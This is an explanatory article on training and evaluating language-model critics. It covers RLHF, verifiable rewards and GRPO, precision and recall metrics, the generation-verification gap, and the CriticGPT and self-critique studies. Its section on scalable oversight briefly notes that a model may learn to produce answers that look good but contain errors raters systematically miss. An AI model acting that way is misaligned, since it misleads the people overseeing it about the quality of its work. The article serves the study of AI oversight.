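# Training language models to critique and evaluate answers

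## What a critic model does and how its work is scored

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and an answer to it, then writes an assessment of the answer, called a critique. The critique explains what is right or wrong with the answer and usually ends in a verdict: correct or incorrect, a score, or a choice between two answers. The model that wrote the answer is called the generator, but also the actor, solver or policy. Generator and critic are often copies of the same model with different instructions or different further training. Reinforcement learning also uses "critic" in an older, unrelated sense, for a value function that estimates future reward and writes no text.

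*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's answer uses startswith() to check whether the path begins with the name of the permitted directory, which works on ordinary inputs. OpenAI's model CriticGPT wrote a critique describing the check as insecure, because a user could get round it with a symbolic link (an entry inside the directory that leads to a file elsewhere) or with a directory whose name begins the same way, such as "/safedir2". The critique recommends using commonpath() or a more robust method. It fits a verdict of "incorrect" on ChatGPT's answer.

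Recognising a bad answer and giving good advice about it are separate skills, as the example shows. The function commonpath() compares two paths as text, one directory at a time. This blocks "/safedir2", but it doesn't block the symbolic link unless the program resolves the link first. A programmer who just switched to commonpath() would have fixed only one of the two vulnerabilities.

Discrimination is a critic's ability to tell good answers from bad ones, regardless of the reasons it gives. Helpfulness is how much a critique helps a person or a model improve the answer or judge it correctly. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a training method around this distinction. The generator answers a question, the critic writes a critique, and the generator uses the critique to write a revised answer. They also tried a version in which a checker with access to the known solutions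 identified the wrong answers, so the critic only had to give advice. Every critic they compared led to better final results in this version. Critics are therefore limited partly by uncertainty about which answers don't need changing.

### The training methods in outline

Critics go through the same stages of training as other language models, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the data and teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert gave the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, executive orders and scraps of web pages. Supervised fine-tuning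 keeps the next-token objective but narrows the text to examples of the output the developers want. They use questions with good answers to train an assistant, and questions and answers with good critiques attached to train a critic.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs instead of copying examples. A reward function scores the outputs, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare outputs, developers train a reward model to predict the raters' preferences, and the language model then trains against that reward model. The reward model is usually scalar, meaning it outputs a single number for an answer's quality and no text.

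Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a rule. In Lambert's example, a model is asked to write a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number. A script runs the code and checks that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. Critics can be scored in the same way when it is already known which answers are right, because a rule can then compare the critic's verdict with the truth.

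Many of these systems use an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each input, the model writes a whole group of outputs. The algorithm scores every output and then works out an "advantage" for each:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one wrong answer. Two end in "incorrect" and receive a reward of 1, and six approve the answer and receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two correct critiques have an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct critiques and lowers it in the other six. A cap limits how far the model can move in one update, and a penalty discourages it from drifting from a reference copy. GRPO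 uses the group mean in place of the separate value function that earlier methods trained, which saves a good deal of memory because that function is typically a network as large as the model.

If all eight critiques earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that input. Lambert reports that many developers therefore train only on problems the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

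### What people want critics for

RLHF is limited by how well its raters judge answers. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that people reviewing a large program or a long essay will overlook some of the bugs and false statements in it, so a model may learn to produce answers that look good but contain errors its raters systematically miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the core of this problem, known as scalable oversight, as getting a reliable reward signal when human supervision is scarce, limited, or less capable than the system being supervised. A critic that points to a specific line and explains the fault gives a rater something to check, which is easier than finding the fault unaided.

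The volume of work to check matters as well as its difficulty. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that AI systems now write more code than people can thoroughly review. By October 2025, OpenAI's automatic reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

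A critique can also go to the generator with no person in between, as in the loop that Xi and colleagues use. Alternatively, in best-of-N sampling, the generator writes N answers and the system keeps the one that the critic rates highest.

The remaining use of a critic is as a source of reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) compares the existing sources, each of which has a drawback. Human labels are expensive. Labels from an AI model are cheap but biased, such as towards that model's own outputs or whichever answer comes first. Verifiable rewards exist only for tasks with a checkable result, which excludes most essays, summaries and advice. A critic that learned on checkable tasks and judged well on the others would fill that gap. All of these uses depend on the hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

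### Scoring the verdict

Take 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A critic flags 15 of the wrong ones and, mistakenly, 12 of the sound ones.

| | Flagged as wrong | Passed as correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound answers | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 15 plus 68 out of 100, or 83%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic catches, 15 out of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that are justified, 15 out of 27, or 56%.

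A critic can have high accuracy without catching any errors. One that approves every answer here has 80% accuracy, only three points below the critic in the table, but zero recall. Recall is just as easy to inflate. A critic that flags all 100 answers has perfect recall, but its precision and accuracy are both 20%. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) therefore reports recall alongside the rate at which a reviewer rejects correct answers, and warns that a reviewer can easily raise its recall by rejecting answers indiscriminately.

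A common remedy is balanced accuracy, the plain average of the critic's success rates on wrong answers and on sound ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions to advanced mathematics problems, uses it, as does *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check answers to questions about medical images. The critic in the table succeeds on 75% of wrong answers and 85% of sound ones, so its balanced accuracy is 80%. The critic that approves everything drops to 50%. *Hard2Verify* also uses the harmonic mean of the two rates, which penalizes a gap between them more heavily and gives the critic that approves everything a score of zero.

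Precision depends on the generator as well as the critic. If the same critic, with its 75% recall and 15% false alarm rate, evaluates 1,000 answers from a much better generator that gets only 40 wrong, it flags 30 wrong answers and 144 correct ones. Its precision falls from 56% to 17%, even though its recall and false alarm rate haven't changed. This makes it hard to compare precision between papers that use different generators.

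Papers also differ in what they count as a positive result. The definitions above count a flaw as positive, which is natural in code review. Work on "verifiers", critics used mainly for their verdicts, often counts acceptance as positive, so precision means the share of accepted answers that are correct. By that definition, the critic in the table has a precision of 93% (68 out of 73), compared with 56% for the same verdicts under the earlier definition.

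The acceptance-based figure helps predict how much a verifier will improve a system that keeps sampling answers until the verifier accepts one. With enough attempts, the system's accuracy approaches the verifier's precision. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as that precision minus the generator's own accuracy. The gain is 13 points in the example and zero for a critic that approves everything. In tests on 144 pairings of generator and verifier, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement from resampling, and did so considerably better with ten attempts than with three.

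How much precision and recall matter depends on what the critic is for. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a checker used during training can afford to be over-sensitive, because missed errors do more damage there than false alarms. A reviewer that reports to people needs the opposite balance, since engineers switch off a noisy tool. They put the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

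Suppose a critic's comment takes 10 minutes to check, saves 30 minutes if it catches a real bug early, and wastes another 20 if it is a false alarm. The average comment then loses the reader about two minutes at 56% precision and saves ten at 80%.

A verifier used in training can reject good answers, which is over-sensitivity, or accept bad ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two runs in which a model learned to program with another model's pass-or-fail verdicts as its reward. The smaller verifier passed slightly more of the correct programs than the larger one (higher recall), but a smaller share of the programs it passed were correct (lower precision), and it provided poor training rewards. The comparison cannot show that low precision was the cause, because there was only one run per verifier and precision also varies with the generator's success rate.

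### Scoring the critique and the revision

A verdict can be right even when the critique above it is useless, so researchers also score the critique. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques from 1 to 7 on whether they covered all the severe problems, whether they caught a particular bug known in advance, whether they contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful they were overall. Longer critiques tended to cover more problems but also to contain more invented ones, so recall trades off against precision within a single critique as well as across a set of verdicts.

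Human ratings are slow. When the right answer is known, a faster test is to let the generator revise its answers, then measure the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right and the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls these the recovery rate and the harm rate. *S²R* (2025) calls them the incorrect-to-correct rate and the correct-to-incorrect rate.

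To continue the example, suppose the generator rewrites only the 27 flagged answers, fixes 9 of the 15 wrong ones and makes 3 of the 12 correct ones wrong. Recovery is 9 of the 20 wrong answers, or 45%. Harm is 3 of the 80 correct answers, just under 4%. Accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. Because the generator rewrites only flagged answers, recovery can't exceed the critic's recall, 75% here, however good its advice, and harm can't exceed its false alarm rate.

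In practice, false alarms seem to cause most of the damage. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science problems, five models reviewed and corrected their own answers. The reviews improved 233 answers and worsened 342. When a right answer became wrong, the main cause in 69.6% of cases was a criticism of something correct.

The net change in accuracy doesn't show how many answers a reviewer repaired or damaged. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a weak reviewer left accuracy on 100 problems unchanged at 52%. This could happen if the reviewer changed nothing, or if its repairs and damage cancelled out. The paper therefore sorts every rejection by its outcome, with separate categories for revisions that change nothing and for those that replace one wrong answer with another.

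Zhang's counts show how much depends on where the generator starts. The models in that study reconsidered their own answers with no new information and no separate critic, but the bookkeeping is the same. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 122 errors and overturned 159 right answers, a net loss of 1.1 points. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B fixed 381 errors and overturned 44 right answers, a gain of 25.5 points. Yet the recovery rate was 35% in both cases, and the harm rate was far worse for the small model, 19.1% against 5.4%. The small model gained because it had begun with only 17% of its answers right, so there was little to spoil and a great deal to fix. The large one had begun at 89%. Zhang gives the relation as

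change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

Revision therefore raises accuracy only when the recovery rate divided by the harm rate is greater than the ratio of right to wrong answers before revision. The recovery rate must be more than four times the harm rate for a generator that is right 80% of the time, and more than nineteen times for one that is right 95% of the time.

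## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing one

Training a critic is worthwhile only if a model can recognise good answers that it could not reliably have written. If judging is as hard as answering, a critic will tend to repeat the generator's mistakes, and its verdicts will add little. Everyday experience suggests that judging is easier, since many people can tell that a story is dull without being able to write a better one.

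### Checking a solution and searching for one

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. A program can check a proposed route through 50 points almost instantly, by confirming that each link exists and that no point repeats. Finding a route can be much harder, because there are about 3 × 10^62 orders in which to visit the points. Good algorithms avoid trying most of these orders, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on large networks.

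Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. Most researchers believe that NP is the larger class, but the question is still open. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that any checker can be turned into a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one. The two skills therefore differ in the time the search takes, and the P versus NP question is whether some cleverer method can always avoid a slow search.

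In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the argument to language models. They treat a reasoning problem as a search for a path through a directed graph, from the premises to the conclusion. Checking a proposed path can fall within TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. Constructing a path can be much harder. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so in principle it could check a solution in one pass even when finding it would take long written reasoning.

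The clearest limit of this argument is that some answers contain nothing to check. A route that visits every point in a network once and returns to its start proves that the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof that works for every network without one. Many verdicts people want from critics resemble the second case. One failing input proves that a program has a bug, but showing that it has none may require examining everything the program does. Recalled facts are even harder to check, because nothing in the date of a battle indicates whether it is right.

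Other tasks have a quick check that is far from obvious. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to verify the product of two large matrices without multiplying them again. To test whether A × B = C, his method multiplies B by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares that with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 rounds, each with a new random column, leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, against a billion for the schoolbook method. The method helps a critic model only if the model has learned it in training.

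Complexity theory describes how the best possible methods behave as problems grow, not which methods a particular model has learned. One theoretical result suggests that a model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers language models that also serve as reward models. The reward for an answer is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model now gives the answer and the probability a reference copy gives it. The paper proves that such a model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin while its chance of producing a right answer grows by no more than a constant factor. Suppose training doubles the probability of a right answer from one in a million to two in a million. The ratio is now 2 for the right answer and almost exactly 1 for the wrong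 ones, which is enough to tell them apart, but the model will still almost never produce the right one. An accompanying experiment with reward models based on Pythia-1B, a small language model, also indicated that they could learn to recognise Hamiltonian cycles without learning to generate them.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap by what a judge's verdicts are worth. Let f be the generator, g the judge, and J the expected score of an answer, which is simply accuracy when right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0. Then

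gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

When the same model both produces and judges the answers, the gap measures how much the model improves by discarding the answers it judges to be bad.

If 40 of 100 answers to a question are right, a judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones will accept 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 40% among all the answers to 64% among the accepted ones, so the gap is 24 points. A judge that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would leave accuracy at 40% and have a gap of zero. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement (here 24 points out of 60, or 40%), because a generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

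A positive gap requires only that the judge accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If half the answers to each question are right, a judge that accepts 50% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones still has a gap of 2.6 points. A small gap doesn't prove that the judge is poor. Song and colleagues filter the answers to each question separately and then average, which distinguishes their measure from the otherwise similar "verifier gain" of Lu and colleagues. If a generator gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time, even a perfect judge can't improve the result, because no question has both right and wrong answers to choose between.

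When a judge chooses between two answers to the same question, Motwani and colleagues express the gap between judging and generating as the average difference in quality between the answers multiplied by the judge's skill. Skill is the chance of picking the better answer minus the 50% expected from guessing, with more weight on pairs that differ more. A generator that is right 40% of the time produces one right and one wrong answer in 48% of pairs. A judge that picks the right one in 75% of those pairs adds 0.48 × 0.25, or 12 points, and raises accuracy to 52%. The gap disappears if the judge can't tell good answers from bad ones or if the generator's answers are all equally good.

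Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had only been pretrained. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each one. On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or below with nearly every method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. Medium and large models had positive gaps when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. When models wrote out their reasoning and then scored answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, although every model's most common score for its own answers was 10.

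The gains were much smaller than in the worked example. In one test, each of three ways of judging answers raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model, which has 72 billion parameters, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7 points.

Complexity theory predicts a large gap between judging and producing answers on sudoku, since the general puzzle is hard to solve and easy to check. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8%, and filtering added 17 points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained less than a tenth of a point, if anything. Song and colleagues suspect that most models saw plenty of mathematics being checked during pretraining but very little sudoku, which could explain why the smaller ones couldn't carry out a check that is easy in theory.

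Trivia questions showed almost no gap at any model size. The largest model answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering improved none of the four models by as much as one point. This fits the view that a model either has the fact or doesn't, and that rereading the answer adds no information.

### Recalled facts and matters of taste

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) complicates the result on trivia by separating three kinds of gap between judging an answer and producing one. A computational gap arises when finding an answer takes more computation than checking it, as with the Hamiltonian cycle. A factual gap is the difference between recognising and recalling, as when a person can pick out a name from a list but could not have remembered it unprompted. An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising fine writing and being able to produce it.

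To study factual questions, researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, so they could control how often a model had seen each one. They trained eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on ten differently worded sentences per fact, with no questions in the training data. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the model to supply the answer, confirm the right answer, and reject a wrong one.

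Every model learned to verify answers before it learned to produce them. At some stages of training, models confirmed and rejected answers with accuracy well above chance but could produce almost none of them. The gap closed as training continued, except in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

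OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern with real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which receive very different amounts of written coverage. Where coverage was thin, the models could neither produce nor verify the answers. With more coverage, they could verify answers but often could not produce them, and with the most coverage they could do both. Extra reasoning effort did not meaningfully change the accuracy of the answers or the overall quality of verification, as one would expect if the models are limited by memory and not computation.

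When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to judge a proposed score, it accepted right ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time, a balanced accuracy of 84%. The 50% and the 84% are on different scales, because guessing would get 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions but almost nothing on exact scores. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract 50 points from the balanced accuracy, which leaves 34 out of a possible 50. That is less than the 50% for producing the score, but it is 68% of the maximum, so whether the model "verifies better than it generates" depends on which of these numbers one compares.

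The model can help settle disputes. Suppose two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and they ask the model to check each claim. The model accepts only the right claim 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

This result probably differs from Song and colleagues' trivia result because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false candidates, and a model that has half-learned a fact can reject many of those. Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers, and a model that has learned something false is likely both to give it as an answer and to approve it. Song and colleagues also used older models and asked for a quick verdict without written reasoning. A model can therefore be better at recognizing facts than recalling them without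 being much good at filtering its own answers. The results also depend on how hard the false candidates are to reject, since "Banana" is easier to rule out as the capital of France than "London".

There is some evidence that models are also better at judging stories than writing them. Motwani and colleagues had two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and pick the overall winner. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the winner with stories generated without any selection. The selected stories won more than half of these comparisons even when the model had only two to choose from. Their advantage grew with the number of candidates and was larger for the bigger model. GPT-5.2's preferences are weaker evidence than a known right answer, since models may share preferences that people don't. However, people preferred the stories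 of a model trained on such self-judgements to those of the original model in 70.5% of comparisons.

### Mathematical solutions

Mathematics offers firmer ground truth, and *Hard2Verify* tests the assumption that judging is easier than producing on problems hard enough that strong models make mistakes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. After unsuitable responses were removed, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained. Human experts marked every step, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, and found 58% of the steps correct.

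The three models then judged their own solutions. For each solution, the paper compares the share of steps that were right (the "solve rate") with the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched the experts' (the "verification rate"). The verification rate was higher for nearly all problems. The paper concludes that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that verifiers may therefore not need to be as powerful as the models they check.

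Comparing the verification rate with the solve rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that approves every step already has a verification rate equal to the solve rate. Its rate exceeds the solve rate as long as it rejects more wrong steps than right ones.

The paper's separate results for right and wrong steps are more informative. The table shows them for five of the 29 judges tested, each of which marked the solutions of all three generators. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. In the final column, a judge accepts a solution only if it approves every step. Of the 200 solutions, 42 were correct throughout.

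| Judge | Right steps approved | Wrong steps caught | All steps judged correctly | Fully correct among accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 61% | 24% |
| Approving everything | 100% | 0% | 58% | 21% |

The best judges did far better than a judge that approves every solution. Keeping only the solutions GPT-5 approved would raise the fully correct share from 21% to 78%. Some of that gain comes from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones and good generators from weak ones, and Song and colleagues' definition of the gap would exclude that part. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, at the bottom of the table, approved nearly everything, so their verdicts were of little use.

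The judges ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve very hard problems, and *Hard2Verify* suggests that verification may require a certain level of solving ability. This counts against the hope that a weak model can check a strong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in solutions it had written itself.

Checking was also slow. Even with official solutions to refer to, the experts needed an average of 90 minutes to mark one response and 63 more to review the marks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write one. Models also judged better when they reasoned for longer. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 on the harmonic mean of the two step-level rates at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgements was hardly better than a single one.

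Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) compared solving and judging problem by problem in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* They tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 400 grade-school math problems and 400 competition problems. Each model first solved the problem. In a separate task, it then read someone else's solution and gave the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none.

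GPT-5 solved 97% of the grade-school problems, but it gave the correct step number, or correctly reported no error, for only 49% of the solutions to them. Among solutions that contained an error, it gave the correct step number for 5%. Both models also assessed solutions much better on problems they could solve. On the competition problems, GPT-5 assessed 71% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem and 25% when it had not.

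The scoring was very strict, so these results may exaggerate how much harder judging is than solving. In one example, the solution swaps the signs of sine and cosine in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 described exactly that mistake but placed it at step 3 instead of step 2, which counted as a failure. The models' combined scores for solutions with and without errors were between 9 and 18 out of 100, while *Hard2Verify* reports 58 for Llama 3.3 70B on the full benchmark from which these problems came. Misnumbered steps may account for much of the difference. The solving scores also look doubtful, because GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the competition problems, while GPT-5 Pro scores above 96% on AIME, a harder contest.

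Problem difficulty may be a simpler explanation for the link between solving and assessing. Both models were usually right about correct solutions, but their judgments of faulty ones were almost always scored as wrong. The models are more likely to solve easy problems, and the supplied solutions to those problems are also more likely to be correct. The two scores would then rise together even if solving a problem didn't help in judging it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that shared difficulty may influence both results.

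### Answers that models can write but not assess

Earlier work argued that the usual order of difficulty does not hold for language models. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to generate expert-like work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They predicted that when a model and a person generate equally well, the person will understand the material better. This does not require the model to be worse at judging than at generating, and the image models in the study were better at judging.

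One study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and crowd workers graded it. In the other, the model chose the right response from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing but worse at choosing, and on 7 sets both did. The models' accuracy at choosing depended heavily on the wrong candidates. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were plainly off the subject, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both conditions.

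In another test, the models often made mistakes when answering questions about passages they had just written. West and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

These results describe the models of 2023, and their inability to judge difficult candidates did not persist in later models. GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*, which were natural errors made by some of the strongest models of 2025. *The Future of Facts* found the opposite order for newly learned facts: models could verify them before they could generate them.

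The same experiments also produced a clear case of the older pattern. After a model had learned an invented fact, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in all the training sentences and continued training. When asked an open question, the model then gave the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify an answer, it accepted both the old and the new. None of the new sentences stated that the old answer was now false, and real-world updates seldom do either.

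GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder version of this mistake with the weekly American singles chart. When asked whether a song held a certain position in a given week, they were more likely to answer yes incorrectly if the song had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was another song chosen at random from the top ten.

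## Critics trained on critiques that people wrote or ranked

The most direct way to train a critic is to pay people to write critiques and fine-tune a model to imitate them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues did this at OpenAI with GPT-3-style models in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Two years later, OpenAI instead had people rank critiques and trained CriticGPT to write the kind they preferred. Both projects aimed to help human raters, so the researchers tested the critics alone and also tested people working with them.

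### Learning to imitate written critiques

In the 2022 study, the generator wrote short summaries that each answered a question about a passage. One passage is a story about a quiet king who does every job himself, and it ends by identifying him as Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary of the setting describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the summary should mention the video game, and the revised summary does.

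Saunders and colleagues trained each model on five related tasks. The table gives the number of training examples for summaries of this kind. The models also trained on other summaries and on question answering.

| Task | What the model reads | What it writes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passage and question | A summary | 6,235 |
| Judge the answer | The above and a summary | Yes or no: does it have flaws? | 31,279 |
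| Critique | The same | One flaw, in words | 15,277 |
| Judge the critique | The above and a critique | Yes or no: is it valid and helpful? | 41,724 |
| Revise | A summary, with or without a critique | A better summary | 14,323 |

OpenAI collected the examples in rounds from labellers paid by the hour, because most of the tasks start from something a model has written. The labellers first wrote questions and summaries. A model trained on these wrote new summaries, which the labellers criticised and revised. A model trained on those critiques then wrote its own critiques, and the labellers judged whether each one was valid and helpful. A summary counted as free of flaws if a labeller found nothing to criticise in it.

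Because one model learned all five tasks, the critic should have access to any information the generator has about its own mistakes. The two yes-or-no tasks also work as filters. A model told to write a critique will do so even if the summary is perfect, so its judgement of the summary can determine whether to ask for a critique, and its judgement of the critique can determine whether to show it to anyone. The score for each judgement is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

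Saunders and colleagues point out that their model, because it imitates labellers' critiques, is unlikely to make a criticism that no labeller would have made. The labels were also noisy. For example, when a summary said only that a story was about a world with an eighth day, one person marked "The answer could mention the Transitioners" as a helpful critique but "The answer should mention the Transitioners" as unhelpful. When two labellers compared critiques, they agreed on the better one only about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People found the model's critiques helpful less often than human-written ones. Further measurements suggested that the models detected some flaws that their critiques left out.

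Only the larger models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries. Revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model first wrote several critiques and picked the one it rated most helpful. Even then, writing eight revisions with no critique and keeping the best may have worked better.

### Testing the critic with labellers

A critic that is worse than people can still help them, because a labeller who reads several suggestions needs only one that they had missed. To test this, Saunders and colleagues assigned six labellers to each question. Two received a summary by the model, two an honest summary by a person, and two a summary that a person had written to mislead, with a subtle flaw. In each pair, one labeller worked alone. The other saw up to eight critiques from the model, sorted by the model's ratings of their helpfulness, and could adopt a critique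 with one click and then edit it.

Labellers who were shown the model's critiques listed about 50% more criticisms than unassisted labellers. They adopted roughly as many of the model's critiques as unassisted labellers found in total, and edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. The assistance added little time beyond about a minute for each extra criticism. Assisted labellers found a fault in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without assistance, and their average rating of those summaries was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. The biggest increase was in minor criticisms, often about something the summary left out, but labellers also found more major and critical flaws.

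Labellers could have listed more criticisms just because they accepted bad suggestions. The misleading summaries can be used to check this, because the people who wrote them also recorded the flaw they planted. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be well below or above 18 points.

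The same authors judged whether the labellers' other criticisms were valid. The valid share barely changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. But labellers with help wrote longer lists, so valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. For someone who wants a complete list of flaws, the extra valid criticisms are worth the extra invalid ones. The increase is less clearly good for someone deciding whether a summary is acceptable, since one invalid criticism may be enough to make them reject it.

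The task was also easy by the standards of scalable oversight. It took people about ten minutes at most, and with enough care they could have found the flaws themselves.

### Planting bugs and ranking critiques

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to critique code rather than summaries, since it is easier to check whether an alleged fault in code is real. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code, mostly Python, that ChatGPT had written in answer to programming questions. One function, for example, was supposed to create several separate empty lists. A contractor changed it so that it created one list and repeated it. The output looked the same at first, but adding an item to any of the lists now added it to all of them.

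After planting a bug, the contractor described it as if they had just found it in a code review. The contractor also ran an existing critic on the altered code three times, and tried a trickier bug if the critic found the first one every time. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably subtler. The researchers twice replaced the critic used for this test during the project, so many of the bugs were tested against an early version of CriticGPT.

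The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated each critique on the scales described earlier, including whether it caught the planted bug and whether it reported bugs that didn't exist, then rated its overall quality relative to the others. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these overall rankings, then trained the critic against it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pretrained model, so differences between them come from later training.

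Planting bugs makes the ranking much easier. To compare two critiques of ordinary code, one about an obscure fault in a library call and the other about error handling, a contractor must work out whether each complaint is true and whether both critiques missed something worse. If the contractor planted a serious bug and only one critique mentions it, that mostly settles which critique is better. Contractors agreed with each other far more often about whether a critique caught the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They also agreed more often about which critique was better overall when they had a description of a known bug.

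The planted bugs also guarantee that there is something to find. Many of ChatGPT's answers have no serious fault, so a critic learns little about finding serious faults from comparisons of critiques of those answers.

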